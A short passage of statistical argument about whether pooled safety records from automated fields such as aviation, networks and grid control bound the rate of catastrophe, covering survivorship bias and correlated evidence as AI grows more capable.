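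The gain lowers the bound for each field, but not for society as a whole. Ten fields with up to one catastrophe every 50 years each could still produce one every five years in total, the same figure as before. Two of the fields also had catastrophes, the 737 MAX in aviation and NotPetya in computer networks, and excluding them after seeing the result would be another case of survivorship bias. With two catastrophes in the 150 field-years, the odds become about 12 to 1 against narrowness. A defender can avoid this by excluding conventional software, but that also removes most of the 150 field-years.

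Pooling the fields also assumes that each one avoided catastrophe independently. If trading programs, autopilots and grid controllers were all harmless because none of them was very capable, their records are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. More capable AI could then remove that protection from all ten fields within a few years.
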